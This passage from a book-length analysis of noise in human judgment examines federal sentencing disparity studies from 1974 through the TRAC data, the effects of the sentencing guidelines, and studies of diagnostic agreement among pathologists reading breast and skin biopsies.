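Geography explained little of the spread, and the choice of judge mattered a good deal more. The ten judges of the Eastern District of New York gave the union official sentences ranging from 5 to 15 years. Their district seemed somewhat harsher than the others, with 96 of its 168 sentences above the median for the case and 57 below it. In the four smallest districts, 61 of 180 sentences were above the median and 90 were below.

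Experience did not bring the judges into agreement, just as it had not for the insurer's staff. Partridge and Eldridge compared the 32 judges appointed by August 1968 with the 18 appointed since July 1971. The two groups' sentences differed significantly in only one of 20 cases, which could easily be chance. With so few judges, the statistical test could generally detect only gaps of around 40 percentage points, so it may have missed a modest effect of experience. But the experienced judges clearly disagreed widely among themselves. They gave at least half of the harshest sentences in every case and at least half of the most lenient in 14 cases.

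The last ten files were meant to show what the judges disagreed about. For instance, half of the judges read that a defendant had pleaded guilty, and the other half that he had been convicted at trial. Other pairs of files varied a defendant's heroin addiction, criminal record or family background. Judges reacted differently to some of these facts. When the researchers asked how a guilty plea would have changed their sentence for a doctor convicted by a jury, 19 judges would have reduced it and 24 would have left it unchanged. But settling these disagreements would not have noticeably narrowed the range of sentences, except possibly in the case of eligibility for youth custody. If pattern noise comes from judges weighing facts differently, no single fact the researchers tested accounted for much of it.

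### The objection to hypothetical cases

The sentences in this experiment did not affect any defendant, just as no customer would pay the premiums in the insurer's audit. Professionals who work from a file, with less information than usual and nothing at stake, may disagree more than they do in real life. Critics can raise this objection to almost any noise audit. Partridge and Eldridge called it the "paper defendant" problem and thought it was probably the most serious one their method faced.

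Partridge and Eldridge were not very worried that the judges never saw the defendants. Meeting a defendant might well have changed individual sentences, but one who made a good impression could get a lighter sentence from every judge, which would lower the whole range without narrowing it. To reduce disagreement, the meeting would have to make the harsh judges more lenient and the lenient ones harsher, and Partridge and Eldridge saw little reason to expect that.

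This argument is plausible, but it doesn't account for cases where a hearing would clear up something the file leaves uncertain. Suppose half the judges assume a defendant is sorry for what he did and half assume he isn't. Seeing him might settle the question and bring their sentences closer together. But the judges rarely found the files inadequate. In the first 20 cases, they declined to pass sentence for lack of information in only 34 of 972 responses, and 16 of those concerned two defendants with histories of heroin addiction.

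The lack of real consequences is harder to dismiss. Partridge and Eldridge point out that a judge inclined to be tough may find it easier when no family will suffer, and that a judge who likes to take a chance on probation needn't worry that a defendant on paper will commit another crime. The responses also showed signs of carelessness, with 37 in the first 20 cases either unlawful or too ambiguous to use.

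Partridge and Eldridge tried to check how much of the disagreement came from judges taking too little care. They reasoned that a lack of care should matter less when judges can fall back on their experience of sentencing many similar offenders. So they looked at eight cases involving offences that almost every established judge would have met, and counted only the 32 judges with more than five years on the bench. These judges' sentences should have been closer together if carelessness had caused much of the disagreement, but they were about as far apart as before. In the extortion case, they still ranged from 3 years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment exaggerated real disagreement only slightly, if at all.

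The check does not fully support that conclusion. Experience may make up for hurried thinking, but it is less likely to replace the sense of responsibility that comes with sentencing a real defendant. A judge with 20 years on the bench could be just as willing as a new one to give a harsh sentence on paper.

A better test would have several judges choose a sentence for a real defendant before one of them imposes it. Some federal courts did something like this in sentencing councils, where judges discussed pending cases together. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel's *Sentencing Councils* (1975) measured disparity in two courts with councils, Chicago and Brooklyn. According to Hofer and colleagues, the judges on these panels reviewed each case independently and chose a sentence before meeting the judge responsible for it. Diamond and Zeisel still found disparity, and inferred that differences in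 the judges' sentencing philosophies were a primary cause. Only one judge was responsible for the final sentence, but the defendants were real, so the use of paper defendants can't fully explain the disagreement.

### What identical files leave out

Giving everyone the same file also removes some of the noise that real defendants face. All the reports in the experiment carried the signature of a fictitious chief probation officer, James E. Miller. In reality, two similar defendants may have different probation officers, who notice different facts and recommend different sentences. Differences between judges then add to the variation already in the files. Insurance applications can vary in the same way, because one broker may describe a risk more favourably than another.

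Probation officers might also reduce disparity, since judges might follow the recommendations of an officer they know, and if that officer is consistent, their sentences would become more alike. Mr. Miller's recommendations made no significant difference in the two cases designed to test them, but he was a stranger to the judges. Partridge and Eldridge thought that, on balance, identical files probably made disparity look smaller than it was. This too is an informed guess, because they had no measurements of how much probation officers' reports varied.

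Partridge and Eldridge made one exception for the Eastern District of New York, which includes Brooklyn. Judges there normally consulted two colleagues in a sentencing council before passing sentence, and the experiment left this step out. They presumed that the district's real sentences varied less than its sentences in the experiment.

Later evidence gives little reason to think that leaving Brooklyn's sentencing council out of the 1974 study made its judges look much noisier than they were. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) used 2,167 real Brooklyn cases from 1956 to 1969 to compare disparity before and after the court introduced its council. Across 12 combinations of crime and type of sentence, disparity increased in six, stayed the same in six and fell in none. The researchers suspected that the council let judges discover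 their differences without encouraging them to resolve them. In Chicago, where judges cared more about reaching consensus, disparity fell in four of nine combinations and rose in one. The researchers called their findings tentative because they had only three councils to study, and real cases differ from one another in ways that identical files do not.

Hofer and colleagues consider simulations like the 1974 experiment powerful evidence that judges differ, but not a good guide to how much they differ in court. Two of their reasons are that hypothetical cases may contain too little information and that researchers may choose cases to provoke disagreement. These hardly apply here, because Partridge and Eldridge used real presentence reports and tried to avoid unusual cases. It remains a problem that the judges' sentences had no consequences, and analyzing those sentences alone cannot show how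 large the effect was.

The absence of a real defendant would need to have had a very large effect to explain away the disagreement. Even if responsibility for a real defendant had halved the standard deviation in the extortion case from four years to two, a pair of judges would still have differed by more than two years on average. This defence relies on real files and familiar work, so it is much weaker for audits that use short invented descriptions or ask professionals to do something they seldom do.

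## The 1981 survey of 208 federal judges and the sentencing guidelines that followed

The 1974 experiment covered only three states, and its rankings gave a rough idea of how much of the noise came from harsh and lenient judges. A national survey five years later can be used to measure both parts of the noise in years of prison. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports interviews with 264 federal trial judges and analyzes the sentences given by 208 of them. It doesn't explain what happened to the other 56. Congress was considering a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and the researchers wanted to find out how large a problem the commission would face.

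### Sixteen offenders on cards

Professional interviewers visited the judges in the autumn of 1979 and showed them 16 cards, eight describing a bank robber and eight a fraudster. Every card listed seven facts: the crime, the offender's age, his criminal record, whether he had led the crime or followed others, whether he had pleaded guilty, how much money was involved and, depending on the crime, whether he had used a weapon or belonged to a criminal organisation. One robber was between 18 and 24 and had no record. He had followed others, pleaded guilty and taken less than $1,000, but a victim was seriously hurt. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine.

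Each fact had two possible values, usually far apart. An offender had either no record or 12 arrests and four convictions, and the sum was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. The researchers balanced the cards so that the robbers and the fraudsters had the same mix of ages, records and roles, so a difference between the two groups' average sentences couldn't come from those factors.

The interviewers asked judges how long an offender should actually serve. This removed a weakness of the 1974 experiment, which hadn't told judges how to allow for parole. Two judges who both wanted a man to spend four years in prison might have written down different sentences, one six years and the other twelve. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a reanalysis of the 1974 data that attributed much of the apparent disagreement to differing assumptions about parole.

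The objection to hypothetical cases has more force against this survey than against Partridge and Eldridge, because seven facts on a card are a poor substitute for a presentence report. Clancy and colleagues reply that earlier research found that people who make sentencing and parole decisions rely on no more than about five factors. They also asked the judges separately how much each fact ought to matter, and the answers closely matched the sentences, with some correlations above 0.9. This suggests that the judges did not answer carelessly, although a judge who answers both sets of questions within 90 minutes has an obvious reason to be consistent.

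### Rebuilding the noise from the published figures

Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and differences between the judges' averages explained 21%. Clancy and colleagues describe the remaining 34% as interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Some of these would be pattern noise, such as one judge being unusually hard on fraud. But an interaction between two facts about the case would not be noise, for example if every judge thought a guilty plea should help an accomplice more than a ringleader. They say that most of the 34% is pattern noise, but their figures allow a firmer answer.

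A sum of squares adds up squared differences over all 3,328 sentences (208 judges × 16 cases). Dividing it by the mean square printed beside it gives its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it contains.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 49,735 | 15 | 3,316 | 45% |
| Judges | 23,916 | 207 | 115.5 | 21% |
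| Interactions | 37,985 | 3,105 | 12.2 | 34% |

The first row has 15 degrees of freedom, the most that 16 cases allow, so it contains every difference between the cases' average sentences, including any special effect of a guilty plea on accomplices. The third row has 15 × 207 = 3,105 degrees of freedom, the number expected if it consists entirely of judges differing over particular cases. So the whole 34% is pattern noise, which here includes occasion noise because each judge saw each card once.

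The published table doesn't give its units, but they must be years. Elsewhere the paper lists how many months each fact added to or subtracted from the average sentence, such as 33 months either way for the type of crime and 21 for the criminal record. Converting these effects to years, squaring them and adding them up over all the sentences gives about 47,000, close to the 49,735 in the first row. In months the total would be 144 times as large.

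Pattern noise is the square root of 12.2, or about 3.5 years. A judge's average over only 16 cases still contains some pattern noise. Removing it gives a level variance of (115.5 − 12.2) / 16 = 6.5, and a level noise of about 2.5 years. The two variances add up to 18.7, so system noise is about 4.3 years, compared with an average sentence of 7 years.

Level noise thus makes up about 35% of the noise variance and pattern noise 65%. In the 1974 rankings, level noise was only about a tenth. The difference may be partly because ranks don't show how many years separate two sentences. The survey also included judges from the whole country, and Southern judges gave substantially heavier sentences than others, which would widen the differences between judges' averages.

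For the decision whether to imprison the offender at all, by contrast, the cases explained 37% of the variation, the judges' averages 10% and interactions 53%. Clancy and colleagues call this disparity modest because the judges' averages explain so little of it. But if the interactions are again pattern noise, as the same design implies, noise makes up 63% of the variation. For yes-or-no decisions, the share explained by cases is nearly equal to kappa, and the judges of 1974 also had a kappa of about 0.37 on whether to imprison. The match is this close partly by luck, because the cases were different.

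For prison terms, one judge's reliability is about 0.46. The variance between cases, after removing the noise in their averages, is (3,316 − 12.2) / 208 = 15.9, and 15.9 / (15.9 + 18.7) = 0.46. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme values for each fact, which increased the differences between cases. If the cases had differed half as much and the noise had stayed the same, reliability would have been 0.18.

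### Why the book gives a smaller gap

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give lower figures for the same survey. They report that two randomly chosen judges' sentences would differ by more than 3.5 years on average, and they divide the noise about equally between level noise and pattern noise.

A few very long sentences stretch the upper end of the distribution. The lognormal model, also used for insurance premiums, allows for this and gives an average gap of about 4.4 years for a standard deviation of 4.3 years. A bell curve with the same standard deviation would give an average gap of 4.9 years.

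The rest of the difference probably comes from how one averages over cases. Suppose that judges' sentences have a standard deviation of 1 year in a minor case and 6 years in a serious one. The average of the two is 3.5 years, which implies a gap of about 4 years between two judges. But the variances are 1 and 36, which average 18.5, and this gives a standard deviation of 4.3 years. If system noise were 3.5 years, removing a level noise of 2.5 years would leave a pattern noise of about 2.4 years, so the two parts would look about equal. An average gap is easier to picture, but the error equation adds squares, so the system noise to use there is 4.3 years, which makes pattern noise clearly the larger part.

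### Robbery, fraud and the purpose of punishment

Because the cards varied the facts systematically, the survey can show what the judges disagreed about, which the 1974 experiment mostly could not. They disagreed most about how to weigh the type of crime, which accounted for 11.7 of the 34 percentage points of pattern noise. Robbers got 9¾ years on average and fraudsters 4¼, but this gap of 5½ years varied from judge to judge, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. Some judges must have punished the two crimes about equally, while others gave robbers nine or ten years more.

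The offender's record accounted for another 4.8 points. Clancy and colleagues also list age (1.5 points), role (1.5), guilty plea (1.0) and the sum of money (2.3), but these smaller figures mean little. The 16 cases allow 15 comparisons, six of which correspond to crime, record and these four facts. The other nine account for the remaining 11 points, or about 1.2 each, so a fact that all judges weighed alike could easily score 1 or 1.5 by chance. After subtracting this chance amount, crime and record together explain about two fifths of the pattern noise.

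Judges also wanted different things from the same sentence. After sentencing, the interviewers asked each judge about the main goal in four of the cases, with five choices:

- general deterrence (discouraging other people from crime)
- special deterrence (discouraging this offender from doing it again)
- incapacitation (keeping him where he can't offend)
- rehabilitation
- retribution

General deterrence was the most common goal, at 33% of answers. A majority chose the same goal in only four of the 16 cases, and the largest majority was 55%. One case described a young man with a long record who had led a small fraud and gone to trial. The 56 judges who gave a goal for him split almost evenly, with each goal receiving between 16% and 24% of answers. Two of them would have agreed about one time in five, as often as if they had chosen at random.

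Judges' sentences varied with their goals. In about half the cases, judges who chose incapacitation gave the longest prison terms, and those who chose rehabilitation generally gave the shortest. The evidence for this link is moderate. Many of the comparisons meet a loose threshold for statistical significance that would be met by chance one time in five, and the judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have picked a goal to fit it. According to Hofer and colleagues, Brian Forst and Charles Wellford found a similar pattern in the same survey, with judges who favoured deterrence and incapacitation giving sentences at least ten months longer than judges with other goals.

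Judges' attitudes and region also mattered, together explaining about 40% of the differences in average prison terms among the 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions. Terms were longer among conservatives than among liberals, and longer among judges who attached more importance to incapacitation. But a computer had selected the predictors from a longer list because they fitted these 116 judges, which exaggerates how well they would predict other judges' sentences.

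Clancy and colleagues suggest that sentences also vary because judges differ in how severe they think a given sentence is. Two judges may agree on how bad a crime was, but if one thinks three years in prison is harsh and the other thinks it is mild, they will choose different terms. To test this, the researchers had judges rate nine combinations of prison, supervision and fine on a seven-point scale, then used the ratings to convert each judge's sentences into severity scores. On this scale, differences in perceived severity explained 39% of the variation, compared with 14% for the facts of the case.

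The idea is plausible, and it resembles the trouble jurors had turning outrage into dollars. But the 39% is weak support for it because the calculation is close to circular. A judge who rates everything as severe gets a high score for perceived severity, and the same ratings give that judge's own sentences high scores. A better test would be whether judges who see prison as harsh impose shorter prison terms.

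### Error or disagreement about values

Two judges can read the same case description equally carefully and still choose different sentences for a young fraudster, because one wants to rehabilitate him and the other wants to keep him off the streets. Neither has misjudged a fact, and adding more judges would not help find the correct sentence, because none exists. The average of their sentences would be a compromise between the two goals, weighted by how many judges happened to favor each.

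The variation was still unfair to defendants, whose sentences depended on which judge they drew. Anderson and colleagues use "disparity" only for variation that comes from who makes the decision. They treat whether the law draws the right distinctions between crimes as a separate question, so researchers can measure disparity without first agreeing on what prison is for.

Some of the pattern noise must have come from passing moods or inattention rather than from differences in values, though the survey can't show how much. But the disagreements over fraud and over the purpose of a sentence look like settled views, which judges would still hold if they were asked to be more careful. Someone with authority over all the judges would have to choose between those views to resolve the disagreements.

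### What the guidelines changed

In the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, sponsored by the liberal senator Edward Kennedy and the conservative Strom Thurmond, Congress created the US Sentencing Commission. The commission's guidelines applied to crimes committed from November 1987, and they work much like a grading rubric. The judge adds and subtracts points for the crime and for the offender's record, and the two totals lead to one of 258 cells in a table. Each cell gives a range of prison terms, and the top of the range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. A judge could go outside the range only by giving reasons that a higher court could review. The act also abolished parole.

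According to Hofer and colleagues, the commission based the points largely on an analysis of what judges had typically treated as relevant, rather than on a single theory of punishment. No one repeated the 1974 experiment under the new rules. Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the commission, considered doing so but doubted that the old files contained enough information to apply the guidelines.

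Researchers instead studied real cases. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over a few hundred cases each judge should get a similar mix of crimes and offenders. If one judge's average sentence is much longer than a colleague's, the difference probably comes from the judge rather than the cases. As with the asylum cases, this method measures only level noise, because judges with the same average may still disagree about particular defendants.

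Anderson and colleagues compared judges' average sentences using 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, excluding offices where cases didn't appear to be randomly assigned. They also allowed for chance, since even identical judges will have slightly different averages. Two judges in the same office would have differed in their average sentences by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93.

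A 17% gap corresponds to level noise of about 15% of the average sentence, compared with 36% in the 1981 survey. The 15% figure is lower partly because comparing judges only within an office removes regional differences. Judges in the same building may also learn each other's habits. Hofer and colleagues suspect that hypothetical cases bring out more disagreement than ordinary cases do.

The timing suggests that the guidelines caused the fall, but they may not have been the only cause. About half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 still fell outside the guidelines, because the crimes were too old or because courts were waiting for a ruling on whether the guidelines were constitutional. A 1986 law had also set mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, and Anderson and colleagues think it may have contributed substantially. In addition, the study measured only the sentences that judges announced.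 Before 1987, the parole authorities had their own guidelines, which may already have evened out the time people actually served.

Hofer and colleagues compared sentences from 1984–85 with sentences from 1994–95, when the guidelines were fully in force. They measured how much of the variation in sentences could be explained by differences between judges, and converted this into months.

| | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
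|---|---|---|
| Judge's share, same 42 judges in nine cities | 2.32% | 1.24% |
| The same in months | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Judge's share, all judges in 41 cities | 2.40% | 1.64% |
| The same in months | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| City's share, 41 cities | 1.81% | 5.64% |

Whether this counts as success depends on which row of the table is used. The judge's share of the variation fell by almost half in the first group and by a third in the second. But sentences had become longer and more varied, so a smaller share could equal as many months as before, or more. A harsh judge added about as many months to a defendant's sentence in 1995 as in 1985. The judge's share fell from 7.5% to 4.6% for drug cases but rose for robbery and immigration cases. The growing differences between cities are harder to interpret, because courts don't assign cases to cities at random and some cities may have had more serious crimes.

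Shares of 2% are far smaller than the survey's 21%, but Hofer and colleagues call such differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg". In one study they cite, the economist Joel Waldfogel examined real cases from northern California before the guidelines. Judges' overall severity explained 2.3% of the variation, and their differing reactions to particular kinds of case explained another 9%. Pattern noise therefore seems to have been much larger than differences in overall severity in real courtrooms too. The random-assignment studies don't show clearly whether the guidelines reduced pattern noise. In Hofer and colleagues' data, the interaction between judge and type of crime rose in the nine cities and fell in the 41.

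The commission's own evaluation came closer to measuring all of the noise, by comparing sentences for closely similar offenders. Among bank robbers with earlier convictions but no weapon, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell from 138 months to 26. But the evaluation covered only eight small groups, and before the guidelines judges had set longer terms because they expected parole. Anderson and colleagues make the more basic objection that the commission counted offenders as similar if they matched on the factors in its own guidelines, so the result mainly confirms that judges were following the guidelines.

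### After the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Judges still had to consult the guidelines but no longer had to follow them. In 2007, *Gall* made it harder for higher courts to overturn a sentence outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart from the range because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

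This was a second natural experiment, in the opposite direction. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Level noise, which these figures measure directly, had doubled. By a rough comparison, the 4.9-month gap of 1986–87 implies a level noise of 4.3 months, so the differences between judges, in months, were at least as large as before the guidelines. They were probably smaller relative to the average sentence, because sentences had grown longer.

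The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), uses data on almost 400,000 defendants and again finds that disparities between judges doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory version. This suggests that some of the earlier agreement came from habit, which the judges who had acquired it kept for a while after the guidelines stopped being mandatory.

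More recent figures come from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants between January 2016 and December 2020. It compares judges' median sentences within each of 159 courthouses. In half the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. The gap was zero in seven courthouses and more than 60 months in five. In Philadelphia, one of the 23 judges had a median of zero and another had a median of 64 months. The medians of Miami's 12 judges ranged from 21 to 37 months.

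These gaps are ranges, so they can't be compared directly with Yang's 5.3 months, which is a standard deviation. A range is the difference between the two most extreme judges in a courthouse and tends to grow with the number of judges, while a standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical judge is from the average. TRAC included every judge with at least 50 sentences and didn't correct for chance, which could produce a gap of several months between identical judges. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in Philadelphia, since judges in the largest courthouses sentenced about 225 people each on average. But we can't tell from these figures whether level noise has grown or shrunk since 2009. TRAC itself concluded that they largely repeat what it found almost a decade earlier.

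### Agreement and rigidity

Many judges disliked the mandatory guidelines from the start. In a 1996 survey cited by Anderson and colleagues, 73% of federal trial judges said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. Critics argued that the rules were too severe and complicated, and forced judges to treat different people alike. Failure to produce agreement was not the judges' main complaint. In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior Justice Department official, urged the commission to leave judges very little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge himself, and he wrote to the commission's new chairman that "the cure is worse than the disease".

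The sentencing law for cocaine shows how a rule can be consistent and still be wrong. It treated one gram of crack as equivalent to 100 grams of powder. The commission later found no sufficient reason for that ratio and proposed treating the two equally, but Congress refused, as Hofer and colleagues recount. Judges who applied the ratio faithfully would have agreed with one another. In terms of the error equation, a rigid rule can reduce noise but add bias, which a noise audit doesn't detect. It can also ignore facts that ought to matter, such as an offender's responsibility for young children.

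Some of the discretion also moved to people whose decisions are harder to see. Under the guidelines, a sentence depended heavily on which charges the prosecutor brought and what quantity of drugs went into the record. An undercover agent could influence the sentence by deciding how much to buy. Only prosecutors could ask for a reduction for a defendant who had helped them. Anderson and colleagues report that in 1994 judges granted such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Philadelphia area. Ilene Nagel and Stephen Schulhofer studied plea bargains in ten districts and estimated that 20% to 35% of guilty pleas led to a sentence other than the one the guidelines strictly required, according to a summary by Hofer and colleagues.

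A fall in the differences between judges therefore overstates the fall in the differences defendants faced. This doesn't show that total disparity stayed the same, because nobody measured how much prosecutors varied before the guidelines. Yang finds that after *Booker*, prosecutors appeared to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case. Some of the apparent disagreement between judges may therefore reflect how prosecutors responded to different judges.

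Congress never replaced the advisory system, as *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* notes. In a 2010 survey by the Sentencing Commission, which Yang cites, 75% of judges said the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory ones.

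## Pathologists and radiologists reading the same slides and images

Researchers who audit doctors can hope to measure error as well as noise if they can establish the right diagnosis. A tumour either has or hasn't invaded the surrounding tissue, whereas a prison sentence has no true value. The objection about paper defendants also carries less weight here, because pathologists diagnose disease by looking at tissue under a microscope, and in an audit they look at the same kind of glass slide as they do at work rather than a description of one.

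### Breast biopsies read by 115 pathologists

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested 115 pathologists from eight US states on slides from 240 breast biopsies. They divided the slides into four sets of 60 and gave each pathologist one set, so 27 to 30 people independently read every slide. The pathologists knew the woman's age and the type of biopsy, and could take as long as they liked. The researchers sorted their diagnoses into four categories:

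- benign without atypia (harmless)
- atypia (abnormal growth that isn't cancer but raises the risk of it)
- ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts)
- invasive cancer

A panel of three internationally recognised specialists had already read all 240 slides separately, then settled their differences in day-long meetings. The 115 pathologists matched the panel's consensus in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. Each row of the table covers one panel diagnosis and shows how the pathologists classified the slides that received it.

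| Panel's diagnosis | Benign | Atypia | DCIS | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Atypia | 35% | 48% | 17% | 0.4% |
| DCIS | 6% | 7% | 84% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 96% |

The pathologists nearly always recognised invasive cancer, but they matched the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings. Of the 27 who read one atypia slide, nine called it benign, 13 atypia and five DCIS. Two of them picked at random would have agreed 35% of the time.

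The edges of atypia seem to be especially hard to locate. Its place in the middle of the scale, where a pathologist can miss it in either direction, can't fully explain this, because DCIS also has a neighbour on each side and the pathologists matched the panel on 84% of DCIS readings. Almost nine in ten of all disagreements with the panel were between neighbouring categories, as one would expect if pathologists see much the same tissue and divide it up differently. An editorial on the study, quoted in the trade magazine CLP, describes breast disease as a continuum, "whereas prescription of treatment requires categorization". If a pathologist reads a woman's atypia as DCIS, she may have unnecessary surgery or radiation.

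The table compares each pathologist with the panel. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) calculated from the same readings that two pathologists agreed with each other on 70.4% of slides. The judges of 1974 agreed at almost the same rate (71%) on whether to imprison a defendant. But two people would agree by chance about 30% of the time when choosing among the pathologists' four categories, compared with 53% when choosing between prison and probation. Kappa was therefore 0.58 for the pathologists and 0.37 for the judges.

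Practice helped somewhat. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Among underwriters and judges, years in the job made little or no difference, though years of service and weekly caseload are different measures of experience.

Many pathologists resented the study. Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes their reaction to the apparent suggestion that nearly a quarter of breast diagnoses might be wrong. The 75.3% figure doesn't support that conclusion. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. In practice, pathologists also usually have several slides per patient and can order special stains or ask a colleague. The study's participants said they would have wanted a second opinion in 35% of the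 test readings.

A similar study of skin lesions shows how much the mix of cases affects agreement. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) gave 187 pathologists slides from 240 moles and melanomas, again with a panel of three specialists as the reference. The pathologists matched the panel in 52% of readings, but only a tenth of the test lesions were in the mildest class, compared with 83% in practice. After reweighting the results to match that mix, the researchers estimated that a panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses in ordinary practice. The estimates were much lower in the middle of the scale, at about 26% for moderately abnormal moles and 35% for the next class up, which includes melanoma that hasn't yet spread beneath the surface layer of the skin.

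### The same slides months later

The skin study also measured occasion noise, which neither the insurance audit nor the sentencing studies could do. At least eight months after the first reading, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again in a different order. Nobody told them they had seen the slides before. The table groups the readings by the first diagnosis.

| First diagnosis | Same pathologist agrees on rereading | A different pathologist agrees |
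|---|---|---|
| Class I: harmless or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% |
| Class II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| Class III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% |
| Class IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% |
| Class V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% |
| All | 67% | 55% |

A pathologist who diagnosed a moderately abnormal mole had about a one in three chance of making the same diagnosis when reading the same slide again. Treatment differs by class. Doctors usually leave a class I mole alone but cut out at least a centimetre of skin around a thin invasive melanoma.

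We can use the bottom row to estimate how much of the system noise was occasion noise. For categories, we use the share of pairs that disagree instead of the average squared gap used for numbers. Two readings by the same pathologist disagreed 33% of the time, and readings by two different pathologists disagreed 45% of the time, so occasion noise made up about 33 / 45 = 73% of the noise variance. The published kappas, 0.57 and 0.42, give almost the same answer.

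The figure is rough, partly because the two rates come from slightly different groups of pathologists. Occasion noise would look too small if pathologists remembered the slides, and too large if they had lastingly changed their minds between the two readings. Still, most of the disagreement between these pathologists apparently came from individual inconsistency rather than settled differences of opinion.

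The breast slides gave a similar result. When 49 of the pathologists reread their slides at least nine months later, they repeated a diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time, while two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time. For invasive cancer, the figures were 92% and 89%.

Occasion noise can be much smaller when the question is narrower. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on pathologists trained to score lung tumours for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide who should get immunotherapy. They judged whether the share of tumour cells with the protein reached a fixed cut-off. When they scored the same 15 samples on a second day, 4.1% of the results changed at a cut-off of 1% and 8.6% at a cut-off of 50%. Training and a clear numerical question may have kept these rates low, and so may memory if the two days were close together.

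### Whether a panel's consensus is the truth

The breast panel's three specialists agreed unanimously on 75% of the slides before they met. On each of the others, at most one of the three possible pairs agreed, so pairs of panel members must have agreed between 75% and 83% of the time on average. Ordinary pathologists agreed with each other 70.4% of the time, so the specialists were only somewhat more consistent.

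Elmore and colleagues also report that the panel members' own first diagnoses matched the final consensus 90.3% of the time, and 80% for atypia. Comparing these figures with the other pathologists' 75.3% and 48% is unfair, because the panel members' readings helped determine the consensus.

The case for consensus is that discussion can correct an oversight. On one slide, two of the three specialists initially missed a tiny area where the cancer had become invasive. A majority vote would have left it out, but the panel confirmed it when they met. Discussion works when there is something definite to find, but it is less clear what it achieves when everyone has seen the same cells and they disagree only about where atypia begins.

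A better test would be whether the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that they predict this better than the other pathologists' diagnoses. Testing this would be hard, since a biopsy may remove the abnormal tissue and treatment changes the course of the disease. The researchers instead looked for slides on which the panel had been divided and its consensus differed from the most common diagnosis among the 115 pathologists. They found 17, and using the most common diagnosis for those slides hardly changed the results. The low agreement on atypia therefore doesn't depend on trusting this particular panel.

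In the skin study, the choice of panel matters more. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pathologists' diagnoses were milder than the panel's in 41.6% of readings and more severe in 6.3%. In the error equation, this is a large bias, but the data can't show whether pathologists across the country underrate dangerous lesions or the panel's three specialists overrate harmless ones.

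General pathologists disagreed with the panel on 66% of the cases it had diagnosed as thin invasive melanoma, and pathologists with special training in skin disease disagreed on 44%. The specialists may be better at recognising melanoma, or they may have learned the same conventions as the panel. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which doctors reread 20-year-old cases without knowing the original diagnosis, and classified about a third of the lesions first diagnosed as abnormal moles as melanoma. If the standard for diagnosing melanoma can change that much in 20 years, a panel's diagnosis partly reflects when its members trained.

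Experts on larger panels also disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues asked eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience to classify 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. The hospitals had collected the lesions consecutively, so the cases weren't selected for difficulty. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For melanoma in situ, the earliest stage, they were unanimous on only 10 of 73 lesions.

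Unanimity among eight people is a demanding test. The overall kappa of 0.70 implies that two of these experts agreed about 80% of the time. That is better than the agreement among the American pathologists, though the German study used four broader categories and an easier mix of cases. In 11 cases, all eight experts independently gave the same diagnosis, and the local hospital's pathologist had given a different one. The hospital was probably wrong in most of those cases.

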